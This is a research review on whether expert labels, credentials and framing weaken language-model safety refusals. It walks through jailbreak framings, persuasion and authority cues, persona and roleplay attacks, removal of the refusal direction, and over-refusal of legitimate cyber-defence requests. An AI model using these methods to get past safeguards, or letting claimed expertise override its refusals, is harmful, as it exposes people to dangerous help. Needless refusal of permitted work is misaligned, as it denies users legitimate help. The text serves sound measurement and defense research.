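# Does telling a model that it is receiving expert-level solutions make its safety refusals easier to bypass?

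## What the claim means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that turn these models into assistants give them safety training, which teaches them to decline certain requests while still helping with the rest. Common methods include rewarding answers that human raters prefer and training the model against a written set of principles. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to give the requested help. The compliance rate is the share of responses that do give the requested help, as judged by a stated grading rule. Safety training can also cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses legitimate requests.

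A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training should have withheld. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis, describes an attacker who wants an answer to a prompt the model would refuse, and submits a modified prompt instead. This attacker can only chat, with no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the operator's standing instructions or earlier messages. Often the request stays the same and only the text around it, called framing, changes. *SafeStart* (2026) describes a blunt kind of framing, templates that wrap a request in wording that discourages refusal. Telling a model that it is receiving expert-level solutions is milder, since it doesn't involve telling the model not to refuse and might be true.

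Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, as when a hospital adapts a model to its own style of discharge letter. It changes the model's weights, so its effects last beyond any one conversation. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) draws on earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless, and that the choice of harmless examples matters.

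### Three readings of "receiving expert-level solutions"

The claim that a model refuses less once it hears that it is receiving expert-level solutions could describe three different set-ups.

Under the labelled-prompt reading, the prompt contains solutions and a line of text attributing them to an expert. For example, a student might paste in two worked answers to a mechanics problem under the heading "from the professor" and ask for a third. The heading is a source label, a statement that a piece of text comes from an expert or a verified source.

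Under the labelled-training reading, the examples used to fine-tune the model carried the label. The worry is that the label becomes a trigger phrase, wording that switches on a behaviour the model rarely or never shows without it.

In the requested-quality reading, the user asks the model to produce expert-level solutions rather than giving it any. This is a looser reading of "receiving", but it is the easiest version to try. It is similar to an expert role, an instruction that the model should answer as an expert.

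These labels describe where a text came from. A user who says "I am a toxicologist" is instead making an expert claim, which is about the user's own standing. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports persuasion experiments that vary who is asking, so its results apply directly to expert claims but only by analogy to source labels.

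The distinctions matter because each set-up has its own confounder. A labelled prompt adds both a label and solutions, and the solutions may act as a precedent whoever wrote them. In labelled training, the fine-tuning may weaken refusals regardless of the label. A request for expert quality may make answers more detailed without making the model more likely to answer, and a grader that rewards detail would score this as extra compliance.

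### No direct test, and two near misses

Eleven searches of arXiv, the web and discussion forums in December 2026 found no direct test of the labelled-prompt or the labelled-training reading. Nobody appears to have published compliance rates for the same requests and solutions with and without an expert label, or for a model fine-tuned on examples with such a label. The evidence on both readings therefore has to come from related experiments.

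Two of those neighbours closely resemble labelled training. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) examined prompt templates, the fixed text that a developer wraps around each user's input. After fine-tuning on harmless data, models were significantly less safe when the test format resembled the training format, but stayed safe when the two differed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested a framing that carries meaning by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The resulting models appeared well behaved in standard tests but misbehaved when the test prompt used a similar educational framing. GPT-4o models trained on the same data showed no such clear pattern.

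Neither experiment used an expert label, and *Conditional misalignment* measured general misbehaviour, not refusals. Together they make the labelled-training reading plausible because they show that wording present throughout fine-tuning can later control the behaviour of at least some models. They don't show how large the effect of an expert label would be.

The missing experiments would not be hard to run. For labelled prompts, a tester would compare how often the model refuses the request alone, the request with unattributed solutions, and the request with the same solutions labelled as expert-level. Comparing the first two would show the effect of adding solutions, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the label. A fourth version that attributes the solutions to a beginner would show whether expertise matters or whether any attribution has the same effect.

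Labelled training needs two models. One learns from labelled examples and the other from the same examples with the label removed, and each then faces test prompts with and without the label. Write C for the compliance rate, with a first subscript for training and a second for the test prompt (L for labelled, 0 for not). The effect of having trained on the label is then

$$(C_{LL} - C_{L0}) - (C_{0L} - C_{00}).$$

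The second bracket removes whatever the label does to a model that never trained on it. This second model has to train on the same examples, because a control model with different training content could differ in safety for reasons unrelated to the label. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless answers written by people left models far more harmful than fine-tuning on the models' own answers to the same question sets.

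### Isolating the effect

All of these designs depend on matched controls, which are prompts that differ from the test prompt only in the feature under study. Meincke and colleagues paired every persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. Tests of labels need such controls too, because a label makes the prompt longer, and the added length alone may change the model's response.

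Running the control arm twice takes little extra effort and shows how much results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The test set should also include legitimate requests. If an expert label raises compliance only on questions that the model should have answered anyway, it has reduced over-refusal without making safety refusals easier to bypass.

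Models pick words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and full help on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is). The grade of the response changed at least once for 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority grade 92.5% of the time. All four models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and larger ones may be more consistent.

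Repeated sampling at the temperature people actually use is a better way to deal with variation between runs than setting the temperature to zero. A temperature of zero made Larsen's models steadier, but 5 to 12% of prompts still changed grade, partly because the grader was itself inconsistent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting, because it alters the model's behaviour and can bias the average.

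A refusal by the model is different from a block by the provider. A commercial service may run filters before a request reaches the model or after the model has answered. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that safety filtering works as a sequence of such checkpoints and examines which of them fails. A label may get a request past an input filter without changing how readily the model itself refuses. Testers should therefore record blocks as a separate outcome and keep blocked conversations in the count. If the label affects which requests get through, dropping the blocked ones would leave the two arms of the test with different requests.

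### Grading the answers

Many responses fall between refusal and full help. A model may decline the core of a request but explain the background, or name the steps but leave out the quantities. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* criticizes yes-or-no scoring for counting a response as a complete refusal when it refuses but still reveals 30% of the harmful information. Meincke and colleagues graded responses on three levels. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, used four, from full refusal to full compliance.

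The results depend on how a tester counts partial refusals. Gondil asked four models to predict their own refusals. Counting only full refusals, rather than both full and partial ones, shifted the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 percentage points and that of Llama 3.1 405B by 0.3, which reversed the ranking of Llama and GPT-5.2. In Larsen's data, the average share of prompts with unstable grades was 24.9% on a three-level scale, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusal. A tester should set the counting rule before looking at the results and report them with partial answers counted each way.

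The grader is usually another model, called an automated judge, because reading 50,000 responses by hand is impractical. Larsen had two judges grade the same 35,005 responses. They agreed on 89.1% of them, but the compliance rate was 5.6% by one judge and 8.3% by the other, which is almost 50% higher in relative terms. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a worse case from earlier jailbreak research. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

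*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked four judges against human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses but also flagged many harmless ones. Three small general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding a sentence of refusal before the harmful content made these three models reverse between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts.

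Such errors shrink the measured difference between two arms. If a judge catches a share r of the compliant responses and wrongly flags a share f of the others, it reports a true compliance rate p as f + (r − f)p, so the true difference is multiplied by r − f. Gao's figures imply that f is about 0.16 for the classifier, so a true rise from 25% to 35% would appear as a rise from 36% to 44%. For one of the general-purpose judges, with r at 0.17 and f near 0.01, the same rise would appear as 5.0% to 6.7%, and most experiments would miss it.

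That calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both arms. An expert label could easily break this assumption by making answers sound more technical or more hedged without changing how helpful they are. Human graders should therefore check a sample from each arm without knowing which arm each response came from. Meincke and colleagues compared their judge with two human raters and found a correlation of about 0.73, which is good but leaves room for a bias of a few points.

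Results are harder to trust when an attack is tried many times and one flagged response counts as success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a single flagged sample gives very low confidence that the model has actually complied, and that several reported success rates fell markedly after correction for the judge's false positives.

### Relative and absolute changes

"Expert framing raises compliance by 40%" could mean a rise from 5% to 7%, in which case the model helps in 2 more of every 100 conversations, or a rise from 50% to 70%, in which case it helps in 20 more. Readers therefore need the baseline to judge how serious the effect is and how much evidence the claim needs.

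Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With independent observations, the number needed in each arm is

$$m = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[P_1(1-P_1) + P_2(1-P_2)]}{(P_1 - P_2)^2}.$$

P₁ and P₂ are the two compliance rates. The z terms set the tolerance for error. They are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Their sum squared is about 7.85. For a rise from 25% to 35%, the term in square brackets is 0.1875 + 0.2275 = 0.415 and the denominator is 0.01, so m is 326, or roughly 330 conversations per arm.

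Those conversations must be independent, which in practice means using 326 different requests. Repeated answers to one request are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, since patients at one clinic resemble each other. They correct for this by multiplying m by the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of observations per group and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 10 samples per request and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so each arm needs about 1,800 conversations, or 180 requests sampled 10 times each.

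| Compliance rate | Relative rise | Absolute rise | Independent conversations per arm | With 10 samples per request, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | 40% | 2 points | 2,210 | about 12,150 |
| 25% to 35% | 40% | 10 points | 326 | about 1,800 |
| 50% to 70% | 40% | 20 points | 91 | about 500 |

An analyst who ignored a design effect of 5.5 would report a standard error 57% too small. That is within the 40 to 60% range that Messing (2026) found for typical evaluation pipelines, as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

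Sampling each request more often helps only up to a point. Under the variance formula in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, the middle row requires at least 326 × 0.5 = 163 requests per arm, no matter how many times each is sampled.

The true ρ may well be higher than 0.5. Gondil found that, depending on the model, only 18 to 75 of 300 requests were neither consistently refused nor consistently complied with. Gondil also reports that almost no request drew refusals 40 to 60% of the time, but this is largely because there were only about three responses per request, so the possible shares are mostly zero, a third, two thirds and one. If ρ were 0.8, the middle row would require about 2,670 conversations per arm.

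Using the same requests in both arms greatly reduces the number of requests needed. Miller shows that this pairing removes the variation the arms share, because a request that is hard to get answered in one arm tends to be hard in the other. If the compliance rates of individual requests correlate at 0.5 across the arms, the value in Miller's illustration, the number needed for the middle row falls to about 100 requests, or 1,000 conversations per arm. If they correlate at 0.8, which is plausible when the two prompts differ by a single line, it falls to about 50 requests.

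These figures apply to one comparison planned in advance. A tester who tries twenty wordings of an expert label and reports the best has made twenty comparisons, and at the 5% level one should look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for this across every comparison run.

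## How a model comes to refuse, and where a statement about expertise can enter

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a language model to continue text from books and the web, but not to refuse requests consistently. Developers teach it to refuse afterwards, usually in two steps. First, they fine-tune the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Then they have the model write many answers and reward the better ones, which makes similar answers more likely. They reward both refusals of harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones.

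Neither step specifies which feature of a request made refusal the right answer, so the model may learn to respond to the harm itself or to wording that often comes with it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. When every refusal opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of one set of harmless questions that sound alarming, like how to blow up a balloon. When the refusals gave reasons without the apology, it answered 71%. In both cases, it complied with between 2% and 6% of harmful requests.

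Wording seems to affect refusal much less when the request really is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested the effects of harm and alarming vocabulary separately in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model. The model refused every harmful request, even those without alarming words. Among harmless requests, it refused 59% of those with alarming words and 8% of those without. If reassuring words work the same way, a statement about expertise would mostly reduce refusals of harmless requests.

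### The refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. Each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and an activation direction is a direction in that space associated with some behaviour.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction for refusal by subtracting one average from another. For layer l and token position i, it is

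$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t).$$

Here **x** is the activation for prompt t, and the two sets D hold 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The positions are the formatting tokens between the user's text and the model's answer. Each layer and position yields a candidate direction, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on separate prompts. Removing it made 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, far less likely to refuse harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

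Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing crime, refusing to guess at an incomplete question and refusing a task beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

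*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found partly separate directions for "I don't know" and "I shouldn't" refusals. Pasting expert solutions into a prompt may supply missing knowledge and so remove some "I don't know" refusals. A tester could mistake that change for weaker safety.

Another revision separates recognizing harm from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused. The researchers then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations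 changed the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar split across layers in a multilingual model. Harm was easiest to detect in the middle layers. The change that accompanies refusal grew towards the late layers, along a direction nearly unrelated to the one for harm.

The refusal signal also appears to form late in training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo-3 7B through training, using the intermediate versions its developers publish. The model's representation of moral content was nearly complete by the end of pretraining, but the final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. Removing this direction eliminated refusals on the test set but barely affected the model's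 moral judgments, which scored 0.75 before and 0.73 after. Refusal in OLMo-3 depended on a narrow signal of harm, but in Llama 3.1 8B it drew on broader moral content, so the finding doesn't hold for every model.

### Why the opening words matter

Each token that a model writes depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a response w₁, …, wₙ to a prompt x is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{k-1}).$$

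An opening apology makes a model most likely to go on to refuse, while an opening such as "Certainly" makes it most likely to help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model opens with a refusal 90% of the time. It ends up refusing in 98% of those cases and in only 10% of the others, so its overall refusal rate is 89%. If some framing cuts refusing openings to 60%, the overall rate falls to 63%, even though the refusal rate after each kind of opening stays the same.

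Recovery is rare even though the model registers the harm as it writes. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three types of jailbreak. A persona prompt left the harm signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal. Reworded requests did the reverse, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. For the first two types, both signals returned strongly once the answer had begun, but too late to change its course. When the researchers trained Llama to link the two signals before and during the answer, the average success rate of attacks fell by a factor of 4.67.

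A statement about expertise could therefore affect the model's assessment of the request or the refusal signal just before the answer begins. In models that reason in writing first, it could also influence refusal through that reasoning.

### Three explanations, and what each predicts

The most charitable explanation is that a credential is evidence about intent. How much evidence depends on who tends to offer it, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose 5% of the people who make a certain request are malicious (M), and that 40% of legitimate askers and 10% of malicious ones state a credential (C). Then

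$$P(M \mid C) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.005}{0.385} \approx 1.3\%.$$

If 80% of malicious askers state a credential, the probability that an asker who states one is malicious is 0.040 / 0.420, or 9.5%. The same claim therefore cuts the risk to about a quarter of its starting value in the first case and nearly doubles it in the second. If 40% of malicious askers state a credential, the claim doesn't change the risk, because both groups are equally likely to make it. Not stating a credential also changes the risk in the first case, where an asker who offers none has a 7.3% chance of being malicious.

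These numbers would change once models started trusting a claim that anyone can type. Malicious askers would then have a reason to type it, which would push their share from 10% towards 80%.

Let p be the probability that the asker is malicious, B the benefit of helping a legitimate asker and H the harm of helping a malicious one. Helping is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)B > pH, or H/B < (1 − p)/p. The limit on H/B is 19 at the original p of 5%, 76 after the reassuring credential and 9.5 after the suspicious one. If the explanation is right, a reassuring credential should make the model start answering requests whose potential harm is between 19 and 76 times the benefit, but still refuse more dangerous ones. A suspicious credential should make it start refusing requests whose potential harm is between 9.5 and 19 times the benefit.

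Models seem to use some estimate of the user's intent. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compresses a model's beliefs about its user into 128 numbers and can write an altered version back into the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting the believed intent from adversarial towards benign cut refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Shifting the believed gender had about as little effect as a random change of the same size.

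That experiment changed activations directly, and typing a credential may not have the same effect. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to recover user attributes from activations. Classifiers trained on users who stated their attributes scored 0.99 on similar users (on a scale where 1 is perfect) but only 0.43 on beliefs that Llama had inferred from natural conversation, so stated and inferred attributes can produce different activations. The edit may also have changed more than believed intent, because trust in AI, tolerance for errors and friendliness lay along nearly the same direction.

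Another explanation is that training rewards both helpfulness and safety, and many jailbreaks set these aims against each other. *Jailbroken* popularized this idea in 2023. A prompt that describes a professional with a deadline, or presents the task as expert work, strengthens the model's tendency to give a good answer without making the request any less harmful. If this is right, the harm signal should remain while the refusal signal weakens.

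Roleplay jailbreaks fit that pattern. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones on the same topic, with and without roleplay framing, in three model families. When the framing defeated a refusal, the difference between the model's internal states for the two requests stayed strong at the request but shrank at the start of the answer. Reversing selected internal changes restored refusal. The effect of each part of the framing depended on the others, so a line that has little effect alone might matter alongside a scenario or detailed instructions.

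Persuasion is closer to an expert claim than roleplay is, and the harm signal often remains with persuasion too. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from Qwen2's harm signal and tested it on persuasive prompts that had jailbroken the model. The detector caught 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%.

The persona a model adopts can also block refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a "compliant persona" direction to Llama 3.1 8B, and refusals fell from 97% to 2%. However, more than half of the new outputs were incoherent, and only 42% gave harmful help. Removing the persona direction in a late layer brought refusals back to 97%. Giving the model an expert role might block refusal in the same way, but a claim about the user does not necessarily change the model's persona.

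The remaining explanation is imitation. Pretraining text is full of people who do what doctors, professors and officials ask, and a model that learned to continue such text may do the same. It would then respond to signs of authority whether or not they indicate anything about the user's purpose, and it should also defer in harmless tasks, for example by accepting an expert's wrong answer. The internal studies above offer little direct support for this explanation. They mainly imply that deference learned in pretraining would have to override a refusal signal that developers added later.

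| Test | Evidence about intent | Competing aims | Imitated deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential from an unrelated field | Little change | Little change, unless it adds pressure to help | Compliance rises |
| A credential that malicious askers overuse | Refusals rise | Compliance rises if the credential makes helping seem more valuable | Compliance rises |
| An expert label on solutions, with nothing said about the user | Little change | Compliance rises if the label raises the standard of the task | Compliance rises |
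| Signals inside the model | Believed intent becomes more benign | Harm signal stays, refusal signal weakens | No specific prediction |

The labelled-solutions row is closest to the title question, and it separates the explanations well. The fact that an expert wrote a worked answer is little evidence of why someone wants the next one. So if such a label weakened refusals in a matched test, intent would be a poor explanation.

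### Charitable readings in written reasoning

Models that reason in writing can produce a justification for helping the user before they answer. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces into 16 categories by function. Intent Assessment covers sentences that question what the user wants without reaching a conclusion. Intent Rationalization covers sentences that justify helping by assigning the user a benign motive. For example, a model might write a question about why the user is asking, then a statement that the user is probably a researcher, and then a list of steps. It can reach that conclusion even if the user never claimed to be a researcher, but a stated credential makes the conclusion easier to reach.

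Related categories cover other kinds of framing. In Constraint Reframing, the model recasts the request as educational or hypothetical, and in Persona Adoption, it takes on a role itself. Refusal Suppression is more direct, since the model identifies the request as one it should refuse and continues anyway.

A model can accept that a user's purpose is legitimate and still refuse. For example, a user asked Gemma 2 9B for a guide to trapping wild birds and opened by citing the research of renowned ornithologists. The model acknowledged the educational purpose but declined, mentioning permits and injury to the animals. This is one of the few published cases in which the prompt refers to experts, but there is no matched version without the reference.

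Open rationalization was uncommon in the dataset. Intent Assessment made up 13.8% of sentences and Intent Rationalization 1.4%. About 70% of the traces that reached harmful content had no cautionary or justifying sentence among the five before it. Some disabling or justifying step came shortly before the harmful content in about 25% of traces from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 16% from OpenThinker 7B.

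The researchers kept only traces already labelled harmful or partly harmful, so these figures describe how harmful traces unfold but can't show how often a charitable reading leads to harm. All the traces came from four open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled most of the sentences, though human annotators agreed well with one another on a sample of 691.

### How well help follows stated intent

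A model that used intent sensibly would give full help for a benign purpose, limited help for an unclear one and little or none for a malicious one. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 models with 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of one task, and the dual-use version could serve either purpose. Four paraphrases of the dual-use version test whether small changes in wording matter.

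The models adjusted poorly. They averaged 0.48 on the dual-use prompts, on a usefulness scale from 0 to 1 where unsafe answers score zero. When a model's benign and dual-use answers were both safe, the dual-use answers scored only 0.04 lower, so most of the loss on dual-use prompts came from unsafe answers.

High-level answers on the original topic were unsafe slightly more often than direct answers (58% versus 52%). Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that instead were unsafe 19% of the time. Outright refusals made up only about 2% of responses to dual-use prompts. A study of expert claims that counted only refusals could therefore find only a very small drop in refusals on such prompts, even if the claims made the answers more dangerous.

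Models gave safe answers to all five paraphrases of a dual-use prompt in 53% of sets, unsafe answers to all five in 21%, and a mix in 25%, even though the meaning had not changed. A single wording of an expert label could easily produce a difference unrelated to expertise, so a tester needs several wordings of both the label and its control.

The prompts express purpose through the request itself, and the researchers did not vary credentials. The scores also depend on one automated judge. Its harm ratings for dual-use answers differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.56 for a single human rater.

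### Does the written reasoning show the real cause?

Sometimes the reasoning does affect the decision. Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning trace of GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, could lead the model to refuse or to comply. A charitable sentence about the user in that trace could therefore change whether the model refuses.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning traces omit a lot. Holmov and colleagues changed the intent that Llama 3.1 8B attributed to the user, and its refusals changed although the prompt stayed the same. A judgment about the user can therefore affect refusals without being written down. Llama 3.1 8B is not a reasoning model, so the experiment couldn't test whether a trace would have mentioned the judgment. However, the researchers cite a finding by the research organization Transluce that frontier models change their behaviour according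 to who they infer the user is, and that their output rarely mentions this.

A model's stated judgment can also differ from what it does. Uppaal and colleagues took dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely, showed it each prompt again and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models chose unrestricted help, which means they had not identified the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although they had already given unsafe detail. Kakkar and colleagues found a similar mismatch between reasoning and answers. Two models' answers received different safety ratings on seven requests, and on two of those requests the model with the safer answer had the larger share of harmful reasoning.

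Testing what caused a decision requires changing the suspected cause and checking whether the decision changes. One way is to run the same requests with and without a credential, then count how often the reasoning mentions the credential when the answer changes. If the credential changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 30, someone who only reads the reasoning will miss the credential's effect in the other 70. Another way is to keep the prompt the same, delete the sentence in the reasoning that attributes a benign motive to the user, and let the model continue from there. If the model still helps just as often, that sentence probably didn't decide the answer.

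## Users presented as experts or authorities

Authority made models more willing to help in some experiments and less willing in others. In a study of 126,000 conversations, models helped with objectionable requests more often when the person asking was a famous scientist. In two studies of legitimate professional work, models more often refused users who stated their role or their authorization. The experiments differ in who holds the authority, how the prompt conveys it and what the user wants.

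### A famous scientist asks

Meincke and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. All three models reasoned before answering. To choose the substances, the researchers started from US government lists of controlled drugs and chemicals, grouped the entries by pharmacological category and ran a pilot on every candidate. They then drew one substance per category, leaving out those that the models always refused or always helped with.

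The study covered seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of its authors. They are authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and one matched control. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of the three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types, for a total of 126,000. An automated judge graded each response as a refusal, as partial compliance if it withheld key details such as quantities, or as full compliance if it gave a substantive procedure with specifics.

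Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Authority raised it from 25% to 35%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, including authority with each of the three models, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant.

The authority prompts told the model that it was a chemistry student and that two people were nearby, a stranger and a world-famous scientist who in reality died decades ago. The stranger asked how to make the substance in the control prompt, and the scientist asked in the test prompt. This is a good control because the scientist's name appears in both prompts and only the person asking changes.

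However, the cue is unlike an ordinary expert claim, because the user never stated a credential and the scene contained no information about the real person typing. If models treated authority only as evidence about the user's intent, the scientist should have made little difference. The rise fits better with the idea that models imitate deference to authority, and the researchers lean towards that explanation. They add that training on human ratings may strengthen the habit by rewarding socially agreeable answers, but they say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

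The unity prompts complicate this explanation. Their control used a similar scene, in which a stranger asks a chemistry student the question. Compliance was 23% in that control and 45% when the student's sister asked instead. The prompt gave the sister no expertise, yet she had about twice the effect of the scientist. Part of the authority effect may therefore come from replacing a stranger with someone the student has a reason to trust or please. A control in which a famous singer asks would help separate expertise from fame.

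The scenario around the request also affected compliance more than the authority within it. Compliance with the seven control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances were the same. The researchers warn that each effect's size depended on how they worded the principle, so the results don't rank the principles.

Authority used one pair of prompts and six substances, so most of its 18,000 conversations were repeats, and the result is less general than that number makes it look. If ρ, the similarity between answers to the same prompt, is 0.5, then 500 repeats give a design effect of 1 + 499 × 0.5 = 250.5. The 9,000 conversations in each arm would then carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, although using the same models and substances in both arms recovers some of the lost precision. The repeats give a precise estimate of the effect for these prompts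 but much less evidence about other wordings and requests.

The researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped. A small change to the prompt is most likely to change the outcome in such cases, so their result does not show that presenting the user as a famous scientist would get help with a request that models always refuse.

### The larger effect in the 2025 pilot

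In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) had reported a much larger effect from 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Persuasion raised overall compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% across requests for instructions to make restricted substances and milder requests for the model to insult the user. Appeals to authority raised compliance with the insult request from 32% to 72%.

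In this case, the user reported that a famous AI developer had promised that the model would help. The expert vouched for the request but didn't make it. In the control, the promise came from someone with no knowledge of AI. That control may have inflated the effect, since the 40-point gap could combine a gain from citing an expert with a loss from citing a non-expert. A version in which the promise came from someone the user didn't describe would show how much each contributed.

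The researchers attribute the smaller overall effect in 2026 partly to the reasoning models, which they consider more resistant, and partly to the pilot's easier request. The authority cue also changed, so the drop from 40 points to 10 doesn't measure how much newer models have improved.

### Authorization in a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students' requests were legitimate, so any refusal was an over-refusal. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates of 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

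When students stated their authorization, for example by saying they were on the defending team, the models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. Among prompts that contained attack-related words, the models refused 50.0% of the time when students stated their authorization and 28.7% when they didn't. The researchers then had a model rewrite prompts to remove the statement, and refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

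Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Justifying a request may signal that it is sensitive and so deserves more scrutiny. Models may also have learned that attackers often claim authorization they don't have.

The main comparison was not randomized. Students chose when to mention their authorization and may have done so mainly when a task sounded dangerous, so the result may reflect the tasks rather than the mention of authorization. Refusal rates differed by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none of those about analysing logs.

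The percentages also come from small samples. The reported rates imply that only about 140 of the 2,390 prompts stated authorization, and that the model refused about 30 of these. Only about ten prompts combined authorization with attack words, so the 50.0% figure reflects roughly five refusals. Authorization doesn't predict refusals well overall either. A classifier using only attack words and authorization scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one using a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827.

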